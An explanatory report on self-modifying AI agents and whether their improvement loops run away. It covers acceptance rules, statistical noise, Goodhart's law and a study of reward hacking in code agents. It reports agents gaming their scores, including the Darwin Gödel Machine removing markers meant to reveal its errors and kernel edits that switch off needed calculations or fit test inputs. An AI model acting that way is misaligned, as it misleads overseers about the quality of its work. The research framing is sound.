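# Whether self-modifying AI agents drift into runaway self-improvement loops

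## What a self-modifying agent is, and what would count as a runaway loop

A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that changes its own instructions, memory, code or weights, and the changed version then does the next round of work. An agent here means a language model plus the software that lets it act by opening files, running commands and calling other programs. The weights are the numbers inside the trained model that determine how it responds. Everything around the model (prompts, tools, stored memory, search procedure) is the scaffold, which some papers call the harness.

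The loop in which a self-modifying agent changes itself raises two separate worries. The agent's ability might grow faster and faster, as each version builds a better one. Or its mistakes might multiply, as each undetected bad change makes the next one more likely.

### One loop, step by step

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) presents the Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, which starts as a programming assistant with a handful of tools. SICA runs on commercial models, mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stay fixed, but it can rewrite its own Python code. It does this in a loop, with four steps in each round.

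It begins with a proposal. The best version so far reads an archive of earlier versions and their results, picks something to improve and writes the change, which can take about an hour. Then comes a test, in which the new version attempts a set of benchmark problems, including 50 from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. The third step is the decision to keep or reject, and SICA makes it with a formula:

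U = 0.5 × (benchmark score) + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Cost and time count per problem, up to the limits in the formula, and running out of time halves the result. Half of U doesn't depend on solving problems, so a change that saves a dollar per problem counts as much as one that raises the benchmark score by five percentage points. In the fourth step, if the new version has the highest U in the archive, it becomes the incumbent, the version that the next round starts from. Otherwise it stays in the archive as a record and the old incumbent tries again.

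Over 15 rounds, SICA's success rate on the 50 bug reports rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. Much of the gain came from plain engineering. For example, the first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and SICA soon wrote itself tools for editing parts of a file. The success rate fluctuated, from 47% at version 9 to 27% at version 13 and 53% at version 14. Version 13 scored lower than version 12 on three of the four benchmarks and was also slower and more expensive, so the formula would not have selected it as the next incumbent. These percentages are now dated, because models have since come close to full marks on SWE-bench, according to Anthropic's mid-2026 report *When AI builds itself*.

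### What an agent can change, and how long a round takes

SICA modifies one layer of itself. Other systems modify lighter or heavier layers, and the choice of layer largely determines the generation time, which is how long one full round takes.

Changes to prompts and memory are the lightest form of self-modification. An agent can write down what worked and read the note at the start of its next task, so a round of self-modification can be as short as one task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists a system called MemCoder that went from 68.4% to 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified by refining a memory of past code changes.

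An edit to scaffold code usually takes minutes to hours. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one of the faster systems, Live-SWE-agent, which extends its own scaffold while working on a bug. Most systems edit between tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these, using the same starting scaffold and the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the results, took an hour and three quarters per edit, including tests. The related Huxley-Gödel Machine took 16 minutes per edit. ELITE, the paper's own system, took under four minutes per edit, but it makes several edits per round, and a round took about half an hour.

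Updates to weights vary widely in size and speed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes updates that take effect while the system is in use from data that developers save for a later training run. Updates made during use can change a small add-on set of weights or the entire model, and can happen within a task. A separate training run on a large model commonly takes hours or days. Small models allow much shorter cycles. In autoresearch, a tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent rewrites the code that trains a small language model, and each training run lasts exactly five minutes. Garry's List reproduces a log of 83 such experiments, of which the agent kept 15. Fortune (2026) reports that applying 20 of autoresearch's tweaks to a somewhat larger model cut training time by 11%. Autoresearch falls just outside the definition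 of self-modification because the small model it trains does not run the next experiment.

The slowest layer is training a successor, a new model that takes over the old one's work. Anthropic's best model was Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop* counts four OpenAI releases between August 2025 and February 2026. A generation takes months, though release dates give only a rough estimate because companies develop several models at once. People also still do part of the work in every such round, unlike in SICA's.

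### Why the decision is a cheap one

A full judgement of a change would cover all the work people want from the agent, including anything the change might have broken. In a loop, it would also cover the later versions that will descend from this one. Nobody can measure all of that every round, so builders use a decision heuristic, a quick rule that stands in for the full judgement. The rule may use a score on a few dozen problems, the result of a single run, or the agent's own opinion of its work. The test that decides whether a change stays is the acceptance rule, and the quick measurement behind it is the proxy score. SICA's U is a proxy score, even if it looks elaborate.

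Even the less expensive ways of testing changes cost much more than proposing them. Testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N runs, and in each run the agent attempts a whole task. SICA's 15 rounds cost about $7,000, or some $470 a round. Robeyns and colleagues note that when the agent settled on a bad idea, running the benchmarks cost more than the long editing session before it.

The comparison by Ren and colleagues shows how much time skipping testing can save. The Darwin Gödel Machine used 810 task runs and took 43 hours, while ELITE used no task runs and took 4.9 hours. In each round of ELITE, the agent writes seven variants of itself, reads their code, and merges the parts it judges compatible. The only outside check is whether the resulting program starts and operates properly. On 60 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to the earlier one, ELITE scored 85.6% and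 the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7%. Because the scores are so close and ELITE is about nine times faster, accepting changes on the agent's own judgment is attractive, at least for anyone who cares mainly about that benchmark.

### Levelling off, runaway growth, runaway error

A loop of this kind can take three courses, illustrated below with invented numbers. Ability starts at 100 on a scale with no upper limit, and the first round adds 8 in both ability columns. The last column counts faults in the agent that the acceptance rule has missed.

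| Round | Levelling off (ability) | Runaway growth (ability) | Runaway error (missed faults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 1 |
| 2 | 112 | 120 | 3 |
| 3 | 114 | 138 | 7 |
| 4 | 115 | 165 | 15 |
| 5 | 115.5 | 205.5 | 31 |

In the levelling-off column, each gain is half the one before, so ability never passes 116. In the growth column, each gain is one and a half times the one before. This ratio between successive gains is the loop gain, and a loop sustains itself when its loop gain is 1 or above. Growth can also run away in calendar time without larger gains, if each round adds 8 points but takes half as long as the last. The two ability columns are identical after one round and 8 points apart after two, so they would be hard to tell apart in a short experiment with a noisy benchmark.

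In runaway error, earlier faults cause later ones. Suppose an agent damages the tool it uses to check its edits, and the benchmark doesn't exercise that tool. Later edits then go through a broken check, so more faults get in, and some of those weaken the checking further. In the table, the number of new faults doubles each round. An agent that picked up one fault every round would also get steadily worse, but its errors would only accumulate, without causing new ones. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares a closed loop that nobody redirects to a loudspeaker feeding back into its own microphone until the sound collapses into noise.

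The proxy score can keep rising throughout if the benchmark does not test for the faults. A score that levels off is therefore some evidence against runaway growth, but it is not evidence against runaway error.

Scores in published runs often level off. In one ELITE run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, the first accepted update raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and four more updates added only 5 points in total, with two drops along the way. SICA gained little on a set of mathematics and science questions that one of its underlying models already answered well unaided. This is partly because the scores are percentages. They cannot exceed 100, so even if an agent keeps improving, its score must eventually level off, and the benchmark could not register runaway growth.

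### Good's argument, and a term with too many meanings

The mathematician I. J. Good described runaway growth in machine intelligence long before any of this software existed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good (1962) had already described the same step more concretely: educate a machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The argument makes a first improvement plausible but leaves open whether the second will be as large. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the premise that would settle this the "proportionality thesis", on which more intelligence always brings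 a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes it among several dozen attempts since Good to describe what the explosion would be.

The most common name for the process today is recursive self-improvement, but people disagree about what the term covers. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, have catalogued how different people use it. Every use involves some feedback from the abilities of models to the improvement of models. Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for full autonomy.

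*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, sets three conditions for recursive self-improvement: the loop is closed, each generation of models brings bigger improvements than the last, and friction does not cancel the gains. Lambert expects the third condition to fail, hence "lossy" in the title. Anthropic, in a report largely about how much AI already speeds up the company's research, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and adds that "we are not there yet". On the loosest definition, that speed-up would count as recursive self-improvement.

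The term's meaning varies, even within a single outlet. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research. In September, Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, also for Axios, required that a model build better versions of itself "without human guidance". Clark has distinguished a "maximalist" sense, in which AI autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the laboratories' productivity speeds up at a compounding rate.

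Autonomy and acceleration are separate properties, and the stricter definitions differ on which one they require. In a separate experiment on the mathematics and science questions, SICA again chose and wrote its own changes but gained little. A company full of human researchers could in principle speed up with every model it trains. The METR researchers dropped "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because they feared this kind of confusion. They ask instead how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

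The rest of this report follows their example in its use of terms. "Self-modification" refers to the mechanism, regardless of its results. "Runaway growth" means that each gain in ability makes the following gains larger or faster, whether or not people are involved. "Recursive self-improvement" appears only where a source uses it, in that source's sense. "Runaway error" means that mistakes compound. It needs a separate name because the older vocabulary doesn't cover it; every definition in Cunningham's collection concerns growth or capability.

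## How the agent decides which changes to keep

An acceptance rule can require anything from a quick look at the changed code to a mathematical proof. Stricter rules let fewer mistakes into the current version of the agent, but they make each round slower and more expensive.

### Proof before every change

The strictest rule is older than language-model agents. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms, which are formal statements that it takes as given. They describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about its environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. One part of the program works on the task in hand. Another searches for a rewrite together with a proof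 of this statement:

expected utility of switching to the rewrite now > expected utility of keeping the present code

Keeping the present code also means continuing the search, so the right-hand side already includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. If the left-hand side is still larger, rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber proves on this basis that every accepted rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. The comparison also covers the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites, which is the full judgement that an easily computed score approximates. If the axioms are true and the utility function captures what people want, such a machine cannot fall into runaway error.

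The machine has to pass over every improvement it cannot prove is worth making. Some have no proof, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. Others have proofs that would take too long to find. Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof search, which is clearly worth the short time it takes to install.

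A Gödel machine keeps a change to itself only if it can prove that the change helps, which isn't possible for most changes to an AI agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new testing tool, which may suit one setup and confuse the agent in another. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would need axioms that predict how a particular language model behaves with the tool, and nobody can write those. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, add that the obstacle is getting an adequate model of a complex learning system and then a proof, rather than uncertainty itself, since the axioms can include probabilities. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a Gödel machine wasn't feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the Darwin version then required a test instead of a proof.

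### A benchmark in place of the proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with an archive that holds one simple coding agent, which can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. At the beginning of each round, the program draws a parent from the archive at random, giving each agent this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that have produced few working children. A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047, so the program picks it about a tenth as often. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the program picks the two about equally often.

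A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and suggests one improvement. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent. The new agent attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and, if it can still edit code, another 50. Only an agent that solves more than 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts 140 more.

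The archive keeps any new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. About half of the new agents in the SWE-bench run met this requirement. An agent's score only affects how often it becomes a parent itself.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed or changed, and the Polyglot figures for those runs come from a small subset of the exercises.

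| Version | Who writes the next change | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | Any archived agent, drawn by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | Always the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | Always the starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | Always the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, self-editing produced almost no improvement. A bad edit made the agent worse at writing the next one, which is how runaway error would begin. Here the agent only stagnated, partly because the program still discarded any agent that could no longer edit code. Always building on the top-scoring agent lowered the SWE-bench score by about ten points. That rule would have passed over two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, because they scored below their own parents.

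### How much of a score is luck

A test on 60 tasks is noisy. An agent that solves half of all such tasks in the long run will rarely solve exactly 30 of a given 60. The standard error, which is the typical size of the miss, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. Suppose the agent produces 20 variants of itself, none better than the parent. The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the best-scoring variant will look about 1.87 × 6.5 = 12 points better by luck alone. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, say it causes part of the trouble with the usual acceptance rule, which keeps any edit that raises the average score.

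In practice some variants really are better than others. Let μ be the average true gain of the variants, σt the spread of their true gains, σn the noise in the score, and e(n) the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. If the gains and the noise both follow normal distributions, then

expected true gain of the best-looking variant = μ + e(n) × σt² / √(σt² + σn²)

If the average edit does slight harm (μ = −1), the true effects of edits have a standard deviation of 2 points (σt = 2), and the noise in scores has a standard deviation of 6.5 points (σn = 6.5), then real differences make up only 4 / 46.25, or about 9%, of the variance in scores. The highest-scoring of 20 variants scores 12.7 points above the average variant, but only about 9% of that lead, or 1.1 points, is real. Subtracting the average harm of 1 point leaves a true gain of 0.1 points.

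| Variants tested | Apparent gain, 60 tasks each | True gain, 60 tasks each | True gain, 600 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +6.9 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| 10 | +9.5 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| 20 | +11.7 | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| 100 | +16.1 | +0.5 | +2.5 |

Trying more variants mostly inflates the apparent gain. Testing 100 variants on 60 tasks each takes the same 6,000 task runs as testing 10 variants on 600 tasks each, but produces less than half the real gain.

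Luck is unlikely to explain large improvements. The best score in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run rose by 30 points. If all 80 new agents had been equally good and had each attempted 200 tasks, luck would have raised the best score by about 9 points. The differences between versions of the system are smaller, but three repeat runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps of eight points or more on that benchmark are probably real too. Noise matters most later, when the remaining improvements are worth only a point or two.

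The effect of a lucky score depends on whether the loop re-scores its current best version. SICA does not, and compares each new version with the best result on record. If the best version has a true level of 50% but scored 62% by luck, a variant that is really five points better has only about a one in seven chance of beating that score. While true quality stays the same, the chance that round k sets a new record is roughly 1 in k, so the loop eventually rarely accepts a change and stalls.

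If the loop rescores the incumbent each round, a lucky earlier score no longer protects it, and the best-scoring of several variants usually beats it. In the example above, true quality then moves randomly up or down by about two points per round, on top of the average change in the table. A loop that always adopted the best-scoring of five variants would lose about eight points over 25 rounds on average.

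*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports this kind of wandering in small language models. In each round, another model suggested a change to the instructions in the prompt, and the loop kept the change if the score rose on the same 40 school mathematics problems. No large improvement was available, but the loop still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those changes did not help when checked on 120 other problems. The smallest model ended up 4.9 points worse. The middle one lost 3.1 points on average, well within the variation between runs, and the largest had no net change. The AIDE² developers, who built another self-improving agent, warn that one false acceptance can derail a search, but the many false acceptances in these simple loops did only modest damage.

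Noise alone therefore leads to stalling or slow decline. It cannot produce runaway growth, because accepting a change by luck does not make the next gain larger. It can lead to runaway error only if a bad change damages whatever writes or checks later changes.

### What a more reliable decision costs

More testing reduces noise, but only with the square root of the number of tasks. To cut the standard error from 6.5 points to 1, an agent must attempt 2,500 tasks per variant instead of 60. Repeating the same 60 tasks averages out the agent's randomness but not the peculiarities of those tasks. Using different tasks in every round would solve that problem, but ZayxShawn points out that an agent rarely has a steady supply of new ones with known answers.

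Paired comparison gets more information from the same runs. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and only the tasks that exactly one version solves are counted. A task is a win if the new version solves it and a loss if the old one does. If the versions are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, so eight wins and no losses would occur by chance once in 256 tries. Five wins and three losses also raise the average score, but a result at least that good would occur by chance 36% of the time.

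Wang and colleagues built a gate, SAGE, that uses this test and also limits the share of already solved tasks that an edit may break. They compared it with the usual rule on agents that edit a document of working instructions, using four models and five benchmarks. Under the usual rule, accepted edits broke between 2% and 46% of the tasks that the agent could already solve. Some of these failures may have occurred because the agent solves those tasks only on some attempts, not because of the edit. With SAGE, accepted edits broke at most about 5%. Final scores were 8.7 points higher on average with SAGE for the same number of proposed edits and the same number of tokens. The paired comparison alone, without the significance test, accounted for 6.2 of those points.

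ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, uses the same pairs but can stop early. It treats each pair as a bet, starting with a stake of 1. Each win multiplies the stake by 1.5, each loss halves it, and the gate accepts the change when the stake reaches 20. That takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the gate checks.

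In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt so that removing it would be a large, known improvement. PACE accepted only that change and used about 18% fewer problem attempts than the usual rule. When the planted improvement was smaller, worth 18 points, PACE achieved only 14 of those points on average. The usual rule achieved all 18 but also accepted some harmful changes.

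SAGE and PACE limit the risk of each decision separately. At a 5% risk per decision, an agent that tests 100 useless changes still accepts up to five of them on average. Wu and colleagues instead set an error budget for the entire run. Attempt k gets an allowance of 5% / (k × (k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.8% for the second and less than 0.05% for the tenth. The allowances add up to no more than 5%, so the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays within 5%, provided each test is valid.

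The experiment used 2,000 simulated runs of a program that adjusts a numerical integration method. A quick test on eight tasks let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs, while the budgeted gate let none through. The gate needed 8.9 times as many evaluations, but the final success rate was only 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the quick test. A plain 5% test on each change did just as well as the gate with slightly fewer evaluations.

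The greater cost is in missed improvements. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number of paired comparisons, where μ is now the true gain as a fraction, α the allowed error and β the acceptable chance of missing the gain:

n = (2 / μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

With an allowed error of 5% and a 20% chance of missing a real gain, detecting a 10-point gain takes about 1,800 comparisons, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 45,000. Sharper tests can use fewer, but small gains still require many. If the allowed error shrinks each round, the number of comparisons needed grows each round. A fixed lifetime error budget protects a loop well against accumulating mistakes, but it also limits how much the loop can change. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of evidence from any single test has a ceiling, such a loop will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs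 forever.

None of these methods can fix a score that measures the wrong thing. In a separate experiment, the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers meant to reveal its errors, and more careful statistics would only have confirmed the resulting score.

### Keeping changes without running tasks

ELITE, a November 2026 system by Ren and colleagues, avoids the noise in scores altogether because it merges seven variants of itself without running test tasks. To make each variant, the model proposes a fix for a specific limitation it has found in its own source code and implements the fix in a separate copy of the same parent. It then assesses which of the copies' mechanisms complement each other, overlap, conflict, are incomplete or are needlessly complicated, and rewrites a compatible selection as one new version. In one round, for example, one copy could report whether a command had failed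 and another could read very long outputs. The merged version returned all 100,000 lines of a long output with the correct error code, which neither copy could do.

The outside checks are ordinary scripts that test whether each copy compiles and changes only the files it is allowed to, and whether the merged version can call its tools and run through its main steps. If the merged version fails, the parent remains the incumbent. The checks are crude, and in one run they rejected seven of 48 copies, six of them by mistake. But without them the agent did not improve. It scored 60.0% on SWE-bench Pro at the start and 59.4% at the end. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) describes a similar check for self-extending agents, in which a language model writes new parts and a compiler decides which ones to admit, so that the model is not "both author and judge". ELITE's model both writes changes and judges them, within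 the limits set by the scripts.

This works partly because most of the proposed changes are good. In the first successful round, six of the seven copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh scored 3.3%. Careful selection adds little when most changes help that much. A version of ELITE that wrote one variant per round and adopted it directly reached 81.7% on SWE-bench Pro, though it gained nothing on two other benchmarks. The Darwin Gödel Machine did poorly without an archive, but it used an older model whose edits more often broke the agent.

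Inspection does not reliably catch harmful changes that look sensible. Both drops in the ELITE run described earlier followed updates that had passed inspection. However, ELITE's improvements carried over to other benchmarks better than its rivals' did. All the agents in this table ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the results for the three full systems are averages of three runs.

| How the system chooses | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
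|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, scores on Pro | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores on Pro | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE, inspection only | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE's variants, best scorer on Pro (one run) | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

The three full systems scored too close together on SWE-bench Pro to rank with 60 tasks. On the other two benchmarks, every ELITE run beat every run of the two Gödel machines. An ELITE run cost an estimated $8, compared with $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and $30 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. ELITE also improved a stronger agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, raising its score from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro and by 8 and 6 points on the other two benchmarks.

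Zhang and colleagues had earlier found better transfer with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agent it evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. But that agent had started from a much lower level, where almost any sound tool would help on any benchmark. The last row of the table isolates the effect of the acceptance rule, because it uses ELITE's way of writing variants but keeps whichever variant scores best on 30 Pro tasks. This produced the highest Pro score in the table, but the Polyglot score fell below the starting score.

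## What happens to a cheap score when it is pushed hard

More testing reduces the effect of luck on a proxy score, but it cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. If the tests for a calculator contain only whole numbers, a calculator that fails only on fractions will pass every time. Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen when someone optimises such a score: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

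### Why the best score is partly error

A candidate's proxy score is its true quality plus an error, and the top scorer's lead usually comes partly from each. On average, the fraction of the lead that comes from quality equals the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* for quality and error that are independent and normally distributed.

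Unlike luck, this kind of error does not shrink with more tests. If quality and error vary equally, half of the top candidate's lead is real, however many candidates the loop tries. True quality therefore keeps rising, but half as fast as the score.

When a trick can score higher than honest work, error makes up a growing share of the score as the score is pushed harder. In an invented example, the score is exact for 999 in 1,000 candidates, whose quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The other candidate uses a trick that always scores 10, although its quality is average.

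| Candidates tried | Chance that the winner uses the trick | Average proxy score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Optimisation pressure is how hard a loop pushes a score, measured here by the number of candidates it tries. A loop that tries a few candidates finds good ones, but a loop that tries many finds a way to raise the proxy score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. This is called reward hacking, and it requires no intention to cheat, because the loop only has to keep whatever scores best.

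### The point where true reward peaks

To observe this, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and having people judge them all is expensive. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a reward model instead. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and it gives each answer a score. One large reward model, with 6 billion weights, served as the "gold standard". The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights on those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

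They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward R followed these curves:

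best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers per question. As the number of answers grows, the proxy score keeps rising, but gold reward goes from 0.90 with 10 answers to 1.18 with 100, peaks at 1.25, and falls to 1.02 with a million.

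One of the questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer with the highest proxy score among 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The top answer among 100 was about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and the gold score for this one recovered to 0.55 with 30,000 answers. Averages over many questions were much more regular. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

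The quality of the proxy mattered more than the size of the model being optimised. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. A language model with 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the proxy keeps rewarding length even when it no longer improves the answers. They also warn that the curves may not hold for a model that can manipulate its proxy deliberately, which their own models were too weak to do.

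In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also account for the amount of training data. If the proxy has learned from M comparisons and the optimised model may move a KL divergence of K from the original, the best achievable true gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K). The curve closely fitted their experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. Moving much further than ln M brings no more true gain, and ln M grows slowly as data are added. When data are the limit, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion. A loop that relies on a learned judge of this kind therefore has steeply diminishing returns, which makes runaway growth less likely.

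### Rare but enormous errors

How badly a proxy fails also depends on its largest errors. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of larger values falls at least exponentially. In a heavy-tailed one, such as that of financial returns, it falls more slowly, and a single extreme value can outweigh all the others.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed errors in the proxy defeat a common safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence that keeps the trained model close to the original. A model can behave as before except that about one in every x answers is one the proxy overrates by x. Each such habit adds about 1 to the average reward. When x is large enough, the model has barely changed, so the penalty is close to zero. The reward can therefore rise without limit while the model remains no more useful than the original.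 If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. An automated search for text with extreme scores found none large enough to exploit in this way. These results don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there were not independent of quality, because the answers that the proxy overrated were also worse. The invented example above works in the same way, since the trick replaces honest work instead of adding to it.

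For code agents, a score with an upper limit gives only partial protection against scoring errors. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, which limits the size of any single error, whereas a measured speed-up has no such limit. But an agent can still reach a 100% pass rate with a program that does nothing useful.

### Visible and real gains in code agents

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), an ICLR workshop paper by four researchers at the company Weco AI, measured reward hacking in loops that rewrite code. The agents ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5. In each run, an agent edited a program for 100 steps, and a tree search used scores on a public test to choose which versions to develop further. The researchers then compared these scores with scores on held-out tests, which the agent never saw and which played no part in the selection.

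Of the 53 tasks, 43 involved GPU kernels, small programs that perform one neural network operation on a graphics processor. The public test measured how fast the kernel ran by itself, and the held-out test measured how fast a whole model trained with the kernel in place. The other ten tasks, from ALE-Bench, required algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. Their public test used a few cases, and their held-out test used the full set. The study counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved the public result but not the held-out one. Each model attempted each task three times in each of five configurations, for a total of almost 2,400 runs.

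Public gains came without real gains in 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimisations. No model was consistently more reliable. In the basic configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of public gains without real gains on kernels (84.0%) and the lowest on algorithms (33.3%), while GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on kernels (70.5%) and the highest on algorithms (55.7%).

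On kernels, reward hacking grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, while the body of the paper defines them slightly differently, as the share of tasks with a public gain minus the share with a real gain. Under either definition, the later steps mostly improved the public score. According to the study, the early steps find most of the legitimate gains, and once a trick is in the code, later edits build on it.

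The definition of hacking is broad enough that it can include legitimate optimisations. Some kernel edits are clearly exploits, such as switching off a calculation that training needs or tailoring the kernel to the input sizes in the test. But suppose a kernel takes up 2% of a model's training time and an agent legitimately makes it twice as fast. Total training time falls by only 1%, which measurement noise could easily hide, and the optimisation would then count as hacking. The 73.8% therefore measures how often the public score was misleading, and the share of runs in which an agent exploited the test is probably lower.

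The study also tested a remedy called retrospection, a form of self-critique. At certain points the model reviews the run's history, including the code changes and their scores, and judges whether it is exploiting the test. If it concludes that it is, a warning goes into the prompts for later edits. The five configurations differ only in what triggers this review.

| What triggers the self-critique | Hacking on kernels | Hacking on algorithms |
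|---|---|---|
| Nothing (basic configuration) | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% chance after each step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| 20% chance after each step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| A new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

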